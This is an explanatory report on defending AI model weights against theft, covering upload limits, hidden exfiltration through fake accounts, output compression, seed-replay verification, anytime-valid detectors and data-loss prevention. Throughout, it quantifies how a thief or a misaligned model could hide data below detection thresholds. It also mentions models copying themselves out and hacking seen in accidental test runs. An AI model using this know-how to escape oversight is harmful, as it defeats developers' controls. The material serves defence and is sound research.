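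### How long a hidden theft takes

The developer might also notice 6 terabytes of unexplained traffic, so a careful thief would disguise it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who has already taken over the servers and can read the weights. The developer inspects the format of everything that leaves, so the thief opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies to them. The number of days this takes is

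T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

M is the size of the weights, and c is the fraction that remains after the thief compresses them. E is the amount of data that each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

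(1 − p)ᵀ.

If the theft would take 100 days and p is 1%, the thief succeeds 37% of the time. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, although they ran their full tests only on small models. Shrinking the weights by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to 6.25 days and raises the chance of success to 94%.

| Daily chance of detection | Success if theft takes 100 days | Success if theft takes 6.25 days |
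|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 52% |

Brown and colleagues themselves assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting a theft each day, because an attacker would adjust its activity to stay hidden. At that rate, even a theft that takes 100 days usually succeeds, so slowing the theft down does little good.

### Fake accounts, images and video

Brown and colleagues' main example has a 3.6-terabyte model and a thief with up to 200,000 fake accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. They assume that hidden data can make up at most a tenth of each reply. Their figures give these times if the thief reaches both maximums.

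| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Time for full weights | Time if shrunk 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 gigabytes | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 gigabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 gigabytes | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 terabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

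A copy shrunk this much would be noticeably worse than the original, but still good enough for some thieves. When the researchers shrank a small model about 28-fold, its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 57% to 48%. Guessing would score about 25%.

The kind of output matters more than any other factor in the table. An upload limit high enough for video barely slows the theft of weights. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble images and sound, and limiting the traffic between them. The language model's servers then only need to send out text.

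Greenblatt doubted that an attacker could produce a huge amount of fake traffic for long, even after taking over most of the developer's computers. The attacker could instead hide data in replies to real customers, who might notice the strange answers. If the attacker could run only 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, stealing the weights through text alone would take about 51 years, even if they were compressed to 1/32 of their size. Whether theft hidden in text output is practical therefore depends largely on how well the developer detects fake accounts, which neither Greenblatt nor Brown and colleagues measured.

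The model also assumes a fixed daily chance of detection, which may overstate how much speed helps the thief. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for how greater activity might make detection more likely. If the daily chance is instead proportional to the amount of hidden data, a thief who works twice as fast faces twice the risk each day for half as many days, so the overall chance of success stays about the same.

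In that case, a tighter limit would delay the theft. It would make the theft more likely to fail only if the developer might also discover the intruder in ways that don't depend on traffic, such as a routine audit of who has access to the servers. The delay itself has some value, though, because a model that takes years to steal may be obsolete by the time the thief can use it.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

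An upload limit helps most against a thief who doesn't try to hide. The table below compares three ways of stealing a 6-terabyte model.

| Speed | Method | Time for full weights | Time if shrunk 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | An open connection of 10 gigabits a second | 80 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Intermediate | All of a limit of 2 terabytes a day | 3 days | 4.5 hours |
| Slow | 1 gigabyte a day hidden in replies | 16 years | 1 year |

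A fast theft can be over before anyone responds, even if an alarm goes off at the start. OpenAI's 30-minute target for raising an alert would be too slow to stop a five-minute theft.

An upload limit slows down a theft of model weights that would otherwise be fast, which gives the developer hours or days to notice the traffic and stop it. The limit also makes the theft easier for monitoring to detect, since a thief who wants to finish quickly has to use most of the available bandwidth.

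The limit doesn't prevent slow theft, because the hidden data travels inside replies that the limit allows. To prevent it, the developer has to check the replies for hidden data or make them too compact to hold much of it.

The faster a developer can respond to a theft, the higher the upload limit can be. OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. If a developer might take that long to notice a theft, and the thief can shrink the weights to 375 gigabytes, the limit has to be below about 54 gigabytes a day, roughly a twentieth of the text OpenAI sends out each day. With a response time of one hour, the limit could be as high as 9 terabytes a day.

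The thief would have to shrink the weights inside the compromised data centre, and the developer might notice the extra computing. Brown and colleagues leave this risk out of their model too, and suggest that a thief could reduce it by working on small pieces at a time.

Greenblatt mentions another defence against slow theft. The developer could regularly rearrange the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a version of this and found that a thief could easily get a single rearranged layer working again, but that recovering the whole model was much harder. They were more optimistic about putting a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when someone copied them. The mark can't stop a theft, but the developer could use it to identify which data centre to investigate.

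### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced upload limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights. Most of the other measures it highlights follow established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic calls the bandwidth controls more experimental.

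Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's network. It reported that setting limits had already improved its staff's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because they first had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also wrote that it might one day have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step towards this.

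Its later descriptions are more modest. The February 2026 risk report claims only that the controls make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". Anthropic repeated this wording in an April 2026 report on the risks of misalignment in its model Claude Mythos Preview, adding that it had not designed these defences specifically against a misaligned model but believed they would make some harmful plans harder to carry out.

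*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next risk report, lists upload limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten and did not identify which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the upload limits have a known weakness. None of these descriptions gives the limit in bytes, so outsiders also can't calculate how long a theft would take.

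Anthropic says it designed these protections to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown attacks. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic believes that no leading AI developer can yet withstand such states. It also expects the incentive to steal models to grow, because every restriction on how customers use a model makes an unrestricted copy more valuable.

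In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems. He notes that Anthropic accidentally gave models open internet access in 141,006 test runs and found three cases of hacking among them only in a later review. The delay is a reason to doubt that Anthropic would quickly notice a model stealing its weights, though the models in these cases weren't doing that.

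An upload limit can cover more traffic than the monitors Anthropic uses to check its models' work, because a limit at the edge of the network can count every byte. The blogger reports that the monitors cover only 0.2% or less of some categories of internal traffic.

### Limits built into the cables

An attacker who controls a developer's computers might be able to switch off a limit that exists only in software. Greenblatt therefore proposes a data centre that enforces the limit physically:

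- The building has thick concrete walls, a metal shield against radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and cables.
- Splitters on the outgoing optical cables send a copy of the signal to several separate counters. The counters use different hardware and have no internet connection, so staff read the totals from a display on each one.
- The outgoing cables are too slow to carry the weights quickly, even if every counter fails.
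- Staff work in groups and watch one another, and guards search everyone who leaves.

The slow cable is the simplest of these protections because it doesn't require anyone to notice or decide anything. An attacker who can reprogram a counter still can't make a cable faster than its hardware allows. But the developer can't easily make it faster either when the number of customers grows.

The monitoring equipment needn't be expensive. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices for recording traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Cankaya intends them to let inspectors verify how a data centre uses its chips, but devices that can copy all the traffic can also measure how much there is.

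*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a draft standard. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated networks within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The developer sets the limit so low that stealing the weights would take impractically long "even if attempts go undetected".

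This is a stronger aim than Anthropic's because it doesn't rely on detection. It also requires more favourable numbers, since the draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Where they are not, the draft calls for other controls. By the 2026 estimates, a popular public chatbot would not meet the size condition.

Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a different case, in which a company uses its models for its own AI research. Much less output then has to leave the enclave, because the developer can keep the model's reasoning inside and send out only a summary of the results, or a plan that less capable models outside can carry out. Anthropic may already have a model suited to this, since Zvi describes one more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that the company reserves for internal use.

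The limit would make some legitimate work much harder, because any transfer too large for it has to travel on encrypted physical drives. Developers who train one model across several distant sites normally exchange large amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites might swap drives once a day instead, but call this speculative and leave open whether such training would be feasible. The draft is a plan for defences that developers could have in place by 2028 or 2029, so it contains no evidence yet of how well those defences work.

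### Misuse, smuggling and small add-on weights

Greenblatt points out that an attacker who has broken into the data centre could misuse the model without stealing it, by running it there unmonitored and sending out only its answers. A thousand pages of instructions for a cyberattack take up about 3 megabytes, far too little for an upload limit to block. Greenblatt thinks this misuse would probably be much less harmful than losing the weights, since the developer can end it by regaining control of the servers.

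A similar incident occurred in April 2026, though it didn't involve breaking into a data centre. According to the summary of Anthropic's August report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

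An upload limit doesn't affect copies of a misaligned model that stay on the developer's own computers, where they could still do harm. Anthropic lists unauthorised copies running on its own computers as a separate danger from a model that escapes to someone else's.

Outsiders can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. The blogger reports that Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the new model better at tasks such as coding or hacking. If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 1 gigabyte, or 0.05% of a daily limit of 2 terabytes. The new model is usually much weaker than the original, but training it this way requires only an ordinary customer account with the original model's provider.

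Someone could also carry the weights out of the building. Storage drives that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket, so Greenblatt wants guards to search staff. Greenblatt also considers attackers who drill through a wall, or who hide a small robot in the building during construction to bring the data out later. These plans require people or equipment on site, so forcing attackers to attempt them would still be a considerable improvement. An attacker could also bypass the upload limit by stealing the drives that SL5 would use for large transfers, along with the encryption keys.

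Upload limits also do little to protect small sets of weights. Many companies adapt a model with public weights to their own work by training a small add-on, often called a LoRA adapter. Anyone can download the public model, so a thief needs to steal only the add-on, which is typically between 10 and 200 megabytes.

Suppose such a model sends a company's staff about 0.7 gigabytes of output a day under heavy use. If the upload limit is just high enough for that, a thief who uses all of it can take a 10-megabyte add-on in about 20 minutes and a 200-megabyte one in about seven hours, so either theft could be finished overnight while the staff are away.

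The refund desk would be better protected because its agent sends little text. Under the shop's limit of 1 megabyte a day, uploading the smaller add-on would take ten days. The larger one would take 200 days, as long as the customer database.

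## Compressing and checking model output so that upload limits bind

A developer that sends customers 1 terabyte of text a day can't set its daily upload limit below that without cutting some of them off, and a thief who used the whole limit could steal a 1-terabyte model in a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would let the same answers fit under a lower limit. The developer could also check that each answer is what the model would have written if nobody had tampered with the server, which leaves a thief little room to hide stolen data in the answers. Researchers have measured both methods, mostly for 1-terabyte models.

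### Compressing text with a shared model

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to compress text. The developer puts copies of the same small model inside and outside the data centre, and they work as follows:

1. The inside copy divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving likelier tokens wider segments.
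2. It keeps the segment for the token that the answer actually contains, divides that segment among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the answer.
3. It sends out a binary number that lies inside the final segment.
4. The outside copy makes the same divisions. At each step it sees which segment contains the number, and so recovers the answer one token at a time.

The width of the final segment is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so the number needs about

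Σ −log₂ p(token)

bits. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the width is 1/64 and the message takes about 6 bits. A token that the model considers 90% likely costs only 0.15 bits, while one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs 10. The small model can be a public one, so the developer loses nothing if someone steals it.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, using a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They trained ten LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, a small public model, each on a different topic such as coding or role-play.

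| Compressor | Compressed size ÷ original size | 1 terabyte becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.18 | 180 gigabytes |
| With an adapter for the wrong topic | 0.13 | 130 gigabytes |
| With an adapter chosen from the customer's question | 0.10 | 100 gigabytes |
| With the right adapter | 0.09 | 90 gigabytes |

Choosing the adapter from the question is the realistic case, because both sides already have the question. The software picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but this did little harm because even an adapter for the wrong topic helps.

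A compression ratio of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token, while Greenblatt's 2024 estimate assumed 0.1 bits. At 1.4 bits, the output in Greenblatt's example would fill 140 terabytes, more than the model's 100 terabytes of weights. A better compressor might narrow the gap, but current ones are far from closing it.

The two copies must also compute exactly the same probabilities. If the probabilities differ slightly, the outside copy can recover a wrong token, and every later token depends on that one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest restarting the code at regular intervals, so that an error spoils only one block of text, but they consider the problem unsolved when the copies run on different machines.

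### Shorter answers

Customers usually want a useful answer rather than one exact sequence of words, so the developer can also ask the model to be brief. In tests on competition maths problems, full solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 compressed to 0.073 of their original size. Having Opus rewrite each solution as succinctly as possible lowered the ratio to 0.039, and keeping the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered it to 0.034.

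The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but when both were compressed, the rewrites took up roughly half as much space. Rewriting mostly removes predictable phrases such as "Step 1", which compress to very few bits anyway.

Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the researchers didn't measure clarity, and a student who asks how to solve a problem may need the steps that a rewrite leaves out.

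### Ten yes-or-no questions

Rinberg and colleagues also tried sending almost nothing. In their protocol, the strong model stays inside the data centre and a weak one outside talks to the customer:

1. The weak model attempts the problem.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a particular step is correct.
3. The strong model answers them, which takes ten bits.
4. The weak model revises its attempt.

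The strong model's side can run an identical copy of the weak model on the same problem and get the same questions, so the questions don't have to cross the barrier. Ten bits replace a full answer, which averaged about 18,000 bits on the competition maths problems.

The researchers tested the protocol with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weak model and Opus 4.5 as the strong one. They took problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger Claude model had solved, and counted how many had correct answers after the protocol ran. For comparison, they had Haiku answer its own questions.

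| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Programming | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Competition maths | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The protocol therefore recovered 23–72% of the gap between the models on the easier tests (the first three rows, plus algebra and a science test) and 7–38% on the harder ones. But Haiku recovered most of this by questioning itself, which requires no data from inside the data centre. Opus's ten bits added at most 9 percentage points, and on competition maths Haiku did better without them. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems.

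Even these results overstate how well the protocol would work in practice, because the researchers gave Opus the correct answers to consult while it replied, which wouldn't be available for a customer's question.

The protocol often fails because Haiku asks the wrong questions. It may check every step of a solution that began with a mistaken assumption, or ask whether to add optional labels to a program whose bug is elsewhere. Asking 100 questions instead of ten barely helped. A weak model also can't work out some answers from a few hints, such as the first five decimal places of √17. The researchers haven't tested the protocol on open-ended work such as giving advice.

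A developer could send ten bits when they were enough and a compressed full answer otherwise. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the rest compressed to 0.09 of their original size, the average would be about 0.045. The upload limit could then fall by only half, because the full answers would account for nearly all the data. The developer would also need a reliable way to tell when the short version had failed.

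Finally, the protocol breaks if the two copies of the weak model produce different questions, because the strong model then answers questions that the outside copy never produced. The developer could fix this by sending the outside copy's questions in through a one-way link, since an upload limit restricts only outgoing data.

### Flagging text that looks unnatural

Compression lowers the limit without checking what the text contains. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) was an early proposal for checking it. A small language model measures the perplexity of all outgoing text, which is how poorly the model predicts the text on average. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish and have a far higher perplexity.

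The filter could raise many false alarms and still work. Karvonen calculates that if the developer let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each day, sending 2 terabytes of weights that way would take 20,000 days.

Natural-looking text can pass a perplexity filter and still carry hidden data. The filter checks only whether a model might plausibly have written a sentence, not whether the developer's model would have written it in reply to that customer.

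### Replaying a response with the same seed

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a stricter check based on how a model generates text. The model gives each possible next token a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed, the starting value for the random number generator, determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed should be able to reproduce the response.

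The developer logs every prompt, response and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the responses and runs the model over each prompt and response together. A single pass gives the scores at every position, so this is typically three to ten times faster than generating the response. The server uses the logged seed to add the same random numbers to the scores, then compares the highest-scoring token at each position with the one the customer received. It scores each position based on the tokens actually sent before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

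An honest response can still contain mismatches, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

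In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different responses. One changed token can alter everything after it. But when they compared tokens position by position with the same seed, more than 98% matched.

The trusted server therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. If it would accept n tokens at some position, a thief can hide at most log₂ n bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. If two tokens were acceptable at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the thief could hide an average of at most 0.02 bits per token, compared with roughly 16 bits if the thief could send any token in the model's vocabulary.

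The measured leak is larger because rounding noise is less regular than that. Rinberg and colleagues tested four public models on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, or about 0.08 bits per token. This would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200.

The paper gives two false alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% later in the text. A rate of 0.01% per token would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest 500-token responses, while a rate of 1% would produce at least one in nearly all of them.

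A busy commercial service may also be noisier than the machines in these tests. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the responses diverged. About 5% of the points on the map had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model on the researchers' own machines. When there is more noise, the trusted server has to accept more tokens, so a thief can hide more data.

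The slowdown also depends on the text. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) repeated the test on six models and found slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary conversations, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker also wrote the prompts. Kezins recommends adjusting the detector's tolerance to how predictable each passage is.

### Who has to stay honest

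These figures assume that the thief controls the servers that write responses but not the rest of the system:

- The trusted server must run its checks correctly, and must not become a way out for the weights itself.
- The log must contain what customers actually received. Otherwise the trusted server could approve a harmless response that nobody was sent.
- The thief must not be able to predict which responses the trusted server will check.
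- The thief must not choose the seeds. With a free choice of seed, a server could keep trying until an honest-looking response happened to carry the right data.
- The thief must have no other channel, such as the timing of responses.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that the trusted server is easier to protect than the servers it checks, because it can be slow, run simple code and stay almost disconnected from other networks.

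The trusted server doesn't need to check every response. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Checking every response would add roughly 10–33% to the computing needed to write them, and checking one in 100 would add a hundredth of that. However, checking a sample after the responses have gone out can only detect a theft. To block a theft, the developer has to hold each response until the trusted server approves it, which makes customers wait.

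Replay also can't detect a misaligned model that hides information through its own choice of words, because the trusted server runs the same model, produces the same words and finds no mismatch. The method detects tampering with the servers, whether by a criminal or by an AI agent that has gained control of them, but it can't detect bad behavior by a model that is running as intended.

### Adding up evidence across responses

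A patient thief can cause so few mismatches that no single response looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) designed a test that combines weak evidence from many responses, described in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

On the four models the researchers tested, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so counting responses with a mismatch isn't enough. But most honest mismatches happen when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch between tokens with clearly different totals is more suspicious. The test uses seven thresholds for the gap between the two leading tokens. For each threshold, they first measure how often honest responses contain a mismatch with at least that gap, and set an upper bound q on that rate.

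The test then works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. It starts with a score of 1, and after each response multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the response contains a wide enough mismatch and 0 otherwise. λ is the size of the bet. It depends only on earlier responses and is 0 unless mismatches have been more common than q.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A response with a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If the server is honest and 10% of responses have a wide mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. If a thief raises the share to 40%, the score typically passes 200 after about 20 responses.

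The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game lasts. The same reasoning limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. The researchers add another 0.5% for the possibility that they set a bound too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

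They tried the test against two attackers. The weaker one doesn't know the seed and can't tell which mismatches will look innocent. The test caught this attacker in every trial on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took the longest, the attacker would have sent only about 60 bytes by then. The test flagged no honest trials.

The stronger attacker knows the seed and can limit mismatches to places where they look innocent. The table gives the share of trials in which the alarm went off within 250 responses, and how many bits per token the attacker was hiding.

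| Model | Slowest leak | Medium leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 46% (0.018 bits) | 100% (0.036 bits) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010 bits) | 100% (0.026 bits) | 100% (0.047 bits) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010 bits) | 0% (0.024 bits) | 2% (0.046 bits) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 0% (0.017 bits) | 0% (0.030 bits) |

The last two models produce three to four times as many honest mismatches as the first two, including more between tokens that weren't close to tied, so the attacker's mismatches stand out less. If a developer's servers sent out 500 billion tokens a day, a leak of 0.03 bits per token would carry about 1.9 gigabytes a day. Stealing 1 terabyte at that rate would take almost a year and a half.

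A large developer might catch slower leaks than this by measuring honest behaviour more precisely. The researchers set their bounds from only 125 responses per model, so the bound q is at least 5.6% even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred among them. With 10,000 responses, q could be as low as 0.07%, which would make a rare but suspicious mismatch much stronger evidence of a leak.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran the 2025 detector for comparison, with an alarm set to go off at the first token it rated dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every honest trial and in none of the trials with the weaker attacker. The false alarms are roughly consistent with the published rate of 0.01%, which would flag at least five tokens in 250 responses, since these contain at least 50,000 tokens. The missed attacks are a more serious problem. The detector rates a token dangerous only if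 it fails the seed check and ranks low among the model's own choices. The attacker's tokens ranked high, so the detector rated them only suspicious.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector, because its designers didn't specify how to combine the ratings of individual tokens into an alarm. They suggested logging suspicious tokens and looking for patterns, which might have caught this attacker. But the comparison still means that a developer can't simply install the 2025 detector and rely on the 200-fold slowdown.

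For the newer test, the developer has to measure honest behaviour while nobody has compromised the servers, or the theft becomes part of the baseline. It has to measure again whenever the hardware, software or mix of customers changes. It must also decide how to group responses for scoring. If it keeps a separate score for each customer, a thief can spread the theft over many accounts and send only a few responses to each. If it keeps one for each of 10,000 servers, a 1% chance of a false alarm per server could mean 100 false alarms.

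### Removing the rounding noise

All these detectors would work better if the same prompt and seed always gave exactly the same response. Any mismatch would then be evidence of a fault or an attack, and a thief could no longer hide data among near-ties. Exact repeatability would also fix arithmetic coding and the ten-question protocol, which fail when the two copies of a model disagree.

Engineers can make a model's output reproducible by having the chip add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a small model produced identical output 1,000 times in a row. The method added about 61.5% to the running cost, which another team later reduced to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a potentially cheaper method that generates text as usual, checks it, and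 redoes any part that came out differently. According to *Vosti* (2026), widely used software for running models already offers related modes.

Karvonen and colleagues expect checks will still have to tolerate some noise, because large services mix several types of chip and software. A developer could avoid this by running its most valuable model on one type of chip, if it accepted slower processing.

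### What compression and replay achieve together

The gains from compression and replay do not multiply, because the two defences work against different thieves. Compression to 0.09 of the original size makes theft 11 times slower, and replay makes it 200 times slower. Multiplying these figures would wrongly turn one day into about six years.

Compression lets the developer lower the upload limit from 1 terabyte a day to 90 gigabytes, which gives it 11 days instead of one to stop a thief who doesn't mind being caught. If the thief wants to stay hidden, replay restricts them to about 0.08 bits per token, or about 5 gigabytes a day at 500 billion tokens a day. Lossless compression doesn't reduce that amount because it leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

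The table assumes that the upload limit exactly matches normal traffic and that the thief can use the whole limit. The last column is for a thief who first compresses the weights by a factor of 16, the low end of what Brown and colleagues consider feasible.

| Defence | Data the thief gets per day | Time to steal 1 terabyte | If shrunk 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limit alone | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
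| With lossless compression | 90 gigabytes | 11 days | 17 hours |
| With replay, thief stays hidden | 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| With both, thief stays hidden | 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| With rewriting and replay, thief stays hidden | 1.3 to 2.7 gigabytes | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Ten bits per answer, no replay | 1.3 gigabytes | 2 years | 7 weeks |

Rewriting adds to the effect of replay because it reduces the number of tokens. If answers become four times shorter, the thief has a quarter as many places to hide data. But the remaining tokens are less predictable, so near-ties are probably more common among them. If hidden capacity falls only in proportion to the compressed size, the gain is about twofold. The table gives the range between these two cases.

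The last row assumes an average answer of 500 tokens, so 500 billion tokens make a billion answers. If the ten-question protocol worked for every answer, it would hold back even a thief who didn't care about being caught, and the developer wouldn't have to trust a log, a seed or a second server. This is the best reason to keep improving it despite its poor results so far. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using it only for the most capable model, while a weaker model with a looser limit writes the text that customers read.

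These times also apply only if the thief needs all the weights. Brown and colleagues assume this too, treating part of a model as worth far less than the whole. A thief who wanted only an adapter would need less time than estimated.

The table is too pessimistic in another respect, because it describes a thief who can read every response. Data hidden in a reply to an honest customer is useless unless the thief can get hold of that reply. Brown and colleagues' thief, who hid data in a tenth of the text sent to 200,000 fake accounts, needed 188 days to steal a shrunken model. If replay cut the hidden share from 10% to 0.5%, the same theft would take about ten years. Kezins's worst case is more relevant here, because the thief writes the prompts for these accounts. The slowdown in that case was 60-fold, equivalent to a hidden share of about 1.7%, and the theft would still take about three years.

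## Small secrets and leaks spread over weeks

Replaying a model's answers can slow the theft of a terabyte to months or years, but a password is only a few bytes long. Suppose a company lets its agents send out a total of 100 megabytes a day and holds an encryption key, a file of 25,000 customer records and a model's weights.

| Target | Size | Time to send it out at 100 megabytes a day | Limit that would make the theft take 90 days |
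|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Less than a second | 3 bits a day |
| Customer file | 50 megabytes | Half a day | 0.56 megabytes a day |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 27 years | 11 gigabytes a day |

The company could raise its limit a hundredfold and still delay the theft of the weights by three months. To delay the theft of the customer file for as long, it would have to cut the limit to about half a megabyte a day, which is less than the shop's one refund agent sends. No usable limit protects the key, because three bits a day isn't enough to send a single letter. (Moskowitz and Kang proposed their small message criterion for secrets like this.)

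### What data-loss prevention looks for

Many companies therefore also inspect what their outgoing data contains. Data-loss prevention, or DLP, is software that looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and blocks it or raises an alert. According to *TrainShield* (2026), a paper on security training, typical systems rely on pattern matching, and more advanced ones also consider the context. A DLP system can combine several checks:

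- Content matching searches for text with a known form, such as a 16-digit card number or a key that starts with "SG." and continues for a fixed number of characters.
- Size and count thresholds flag a file over 10 megabytes, say, or a message that contains more than 20 customer records.
- Totals per user add up everything that one person or agent has sent that day.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes how to apply DLP to agents that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The software scans every input to the agent and every response from a tool. When it finds sensitive data, it removes the data, blocks the whole operation or, in less serious cases, lets the data through and alerts the security team. The rules can differ by tool and user, so the shop could allow card numbers in calls to its payment company but not in messages to customers.

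Small companies often have much weaker protection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that most small and medium-sized businesses have no data loss prevention (DLP) and at best might get a basic alert when an outgoing connection is extremely large. Intruders commonly split their transfers to stay under such thresholds, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) documents.

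A thief could stay under a threshold of 10 megabytes per transfer by sending the 50-megabyte customer file in 50 one-megabyte pieces. A daily limit of 20 megabytes per user would stop the 21st piece, but the thief could still send the whole file over three days, or in one day with three accounts.

### What pattern matching misses

Tests of secret scanners, which search code and web pages for passwords and keys left there by mistake, give some idea of how well content matching works. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) and *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) each tested nine scanners.

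| Scanner | Year of test | Share of alerts that were real secrets | Share of secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 2023 | 75% | 6% |
| Titus | 2026 | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| SecretSifter | 2026 | 86.3% | 77.8% |

In the 2023 test, GitHub's scanner had the most accurate alerts, but five of the nine tools raised more than 13 false alarms for every real secret. A data loss prevention (DLP) system that wrongly blocked messages at that rate would be unusable. In the 2026 test, SecretSifter had the best overall score but still missed 43 of 194 credentials. The two tests used different collections of secrets, so their results can't be compared to tell whether scanners have improved.

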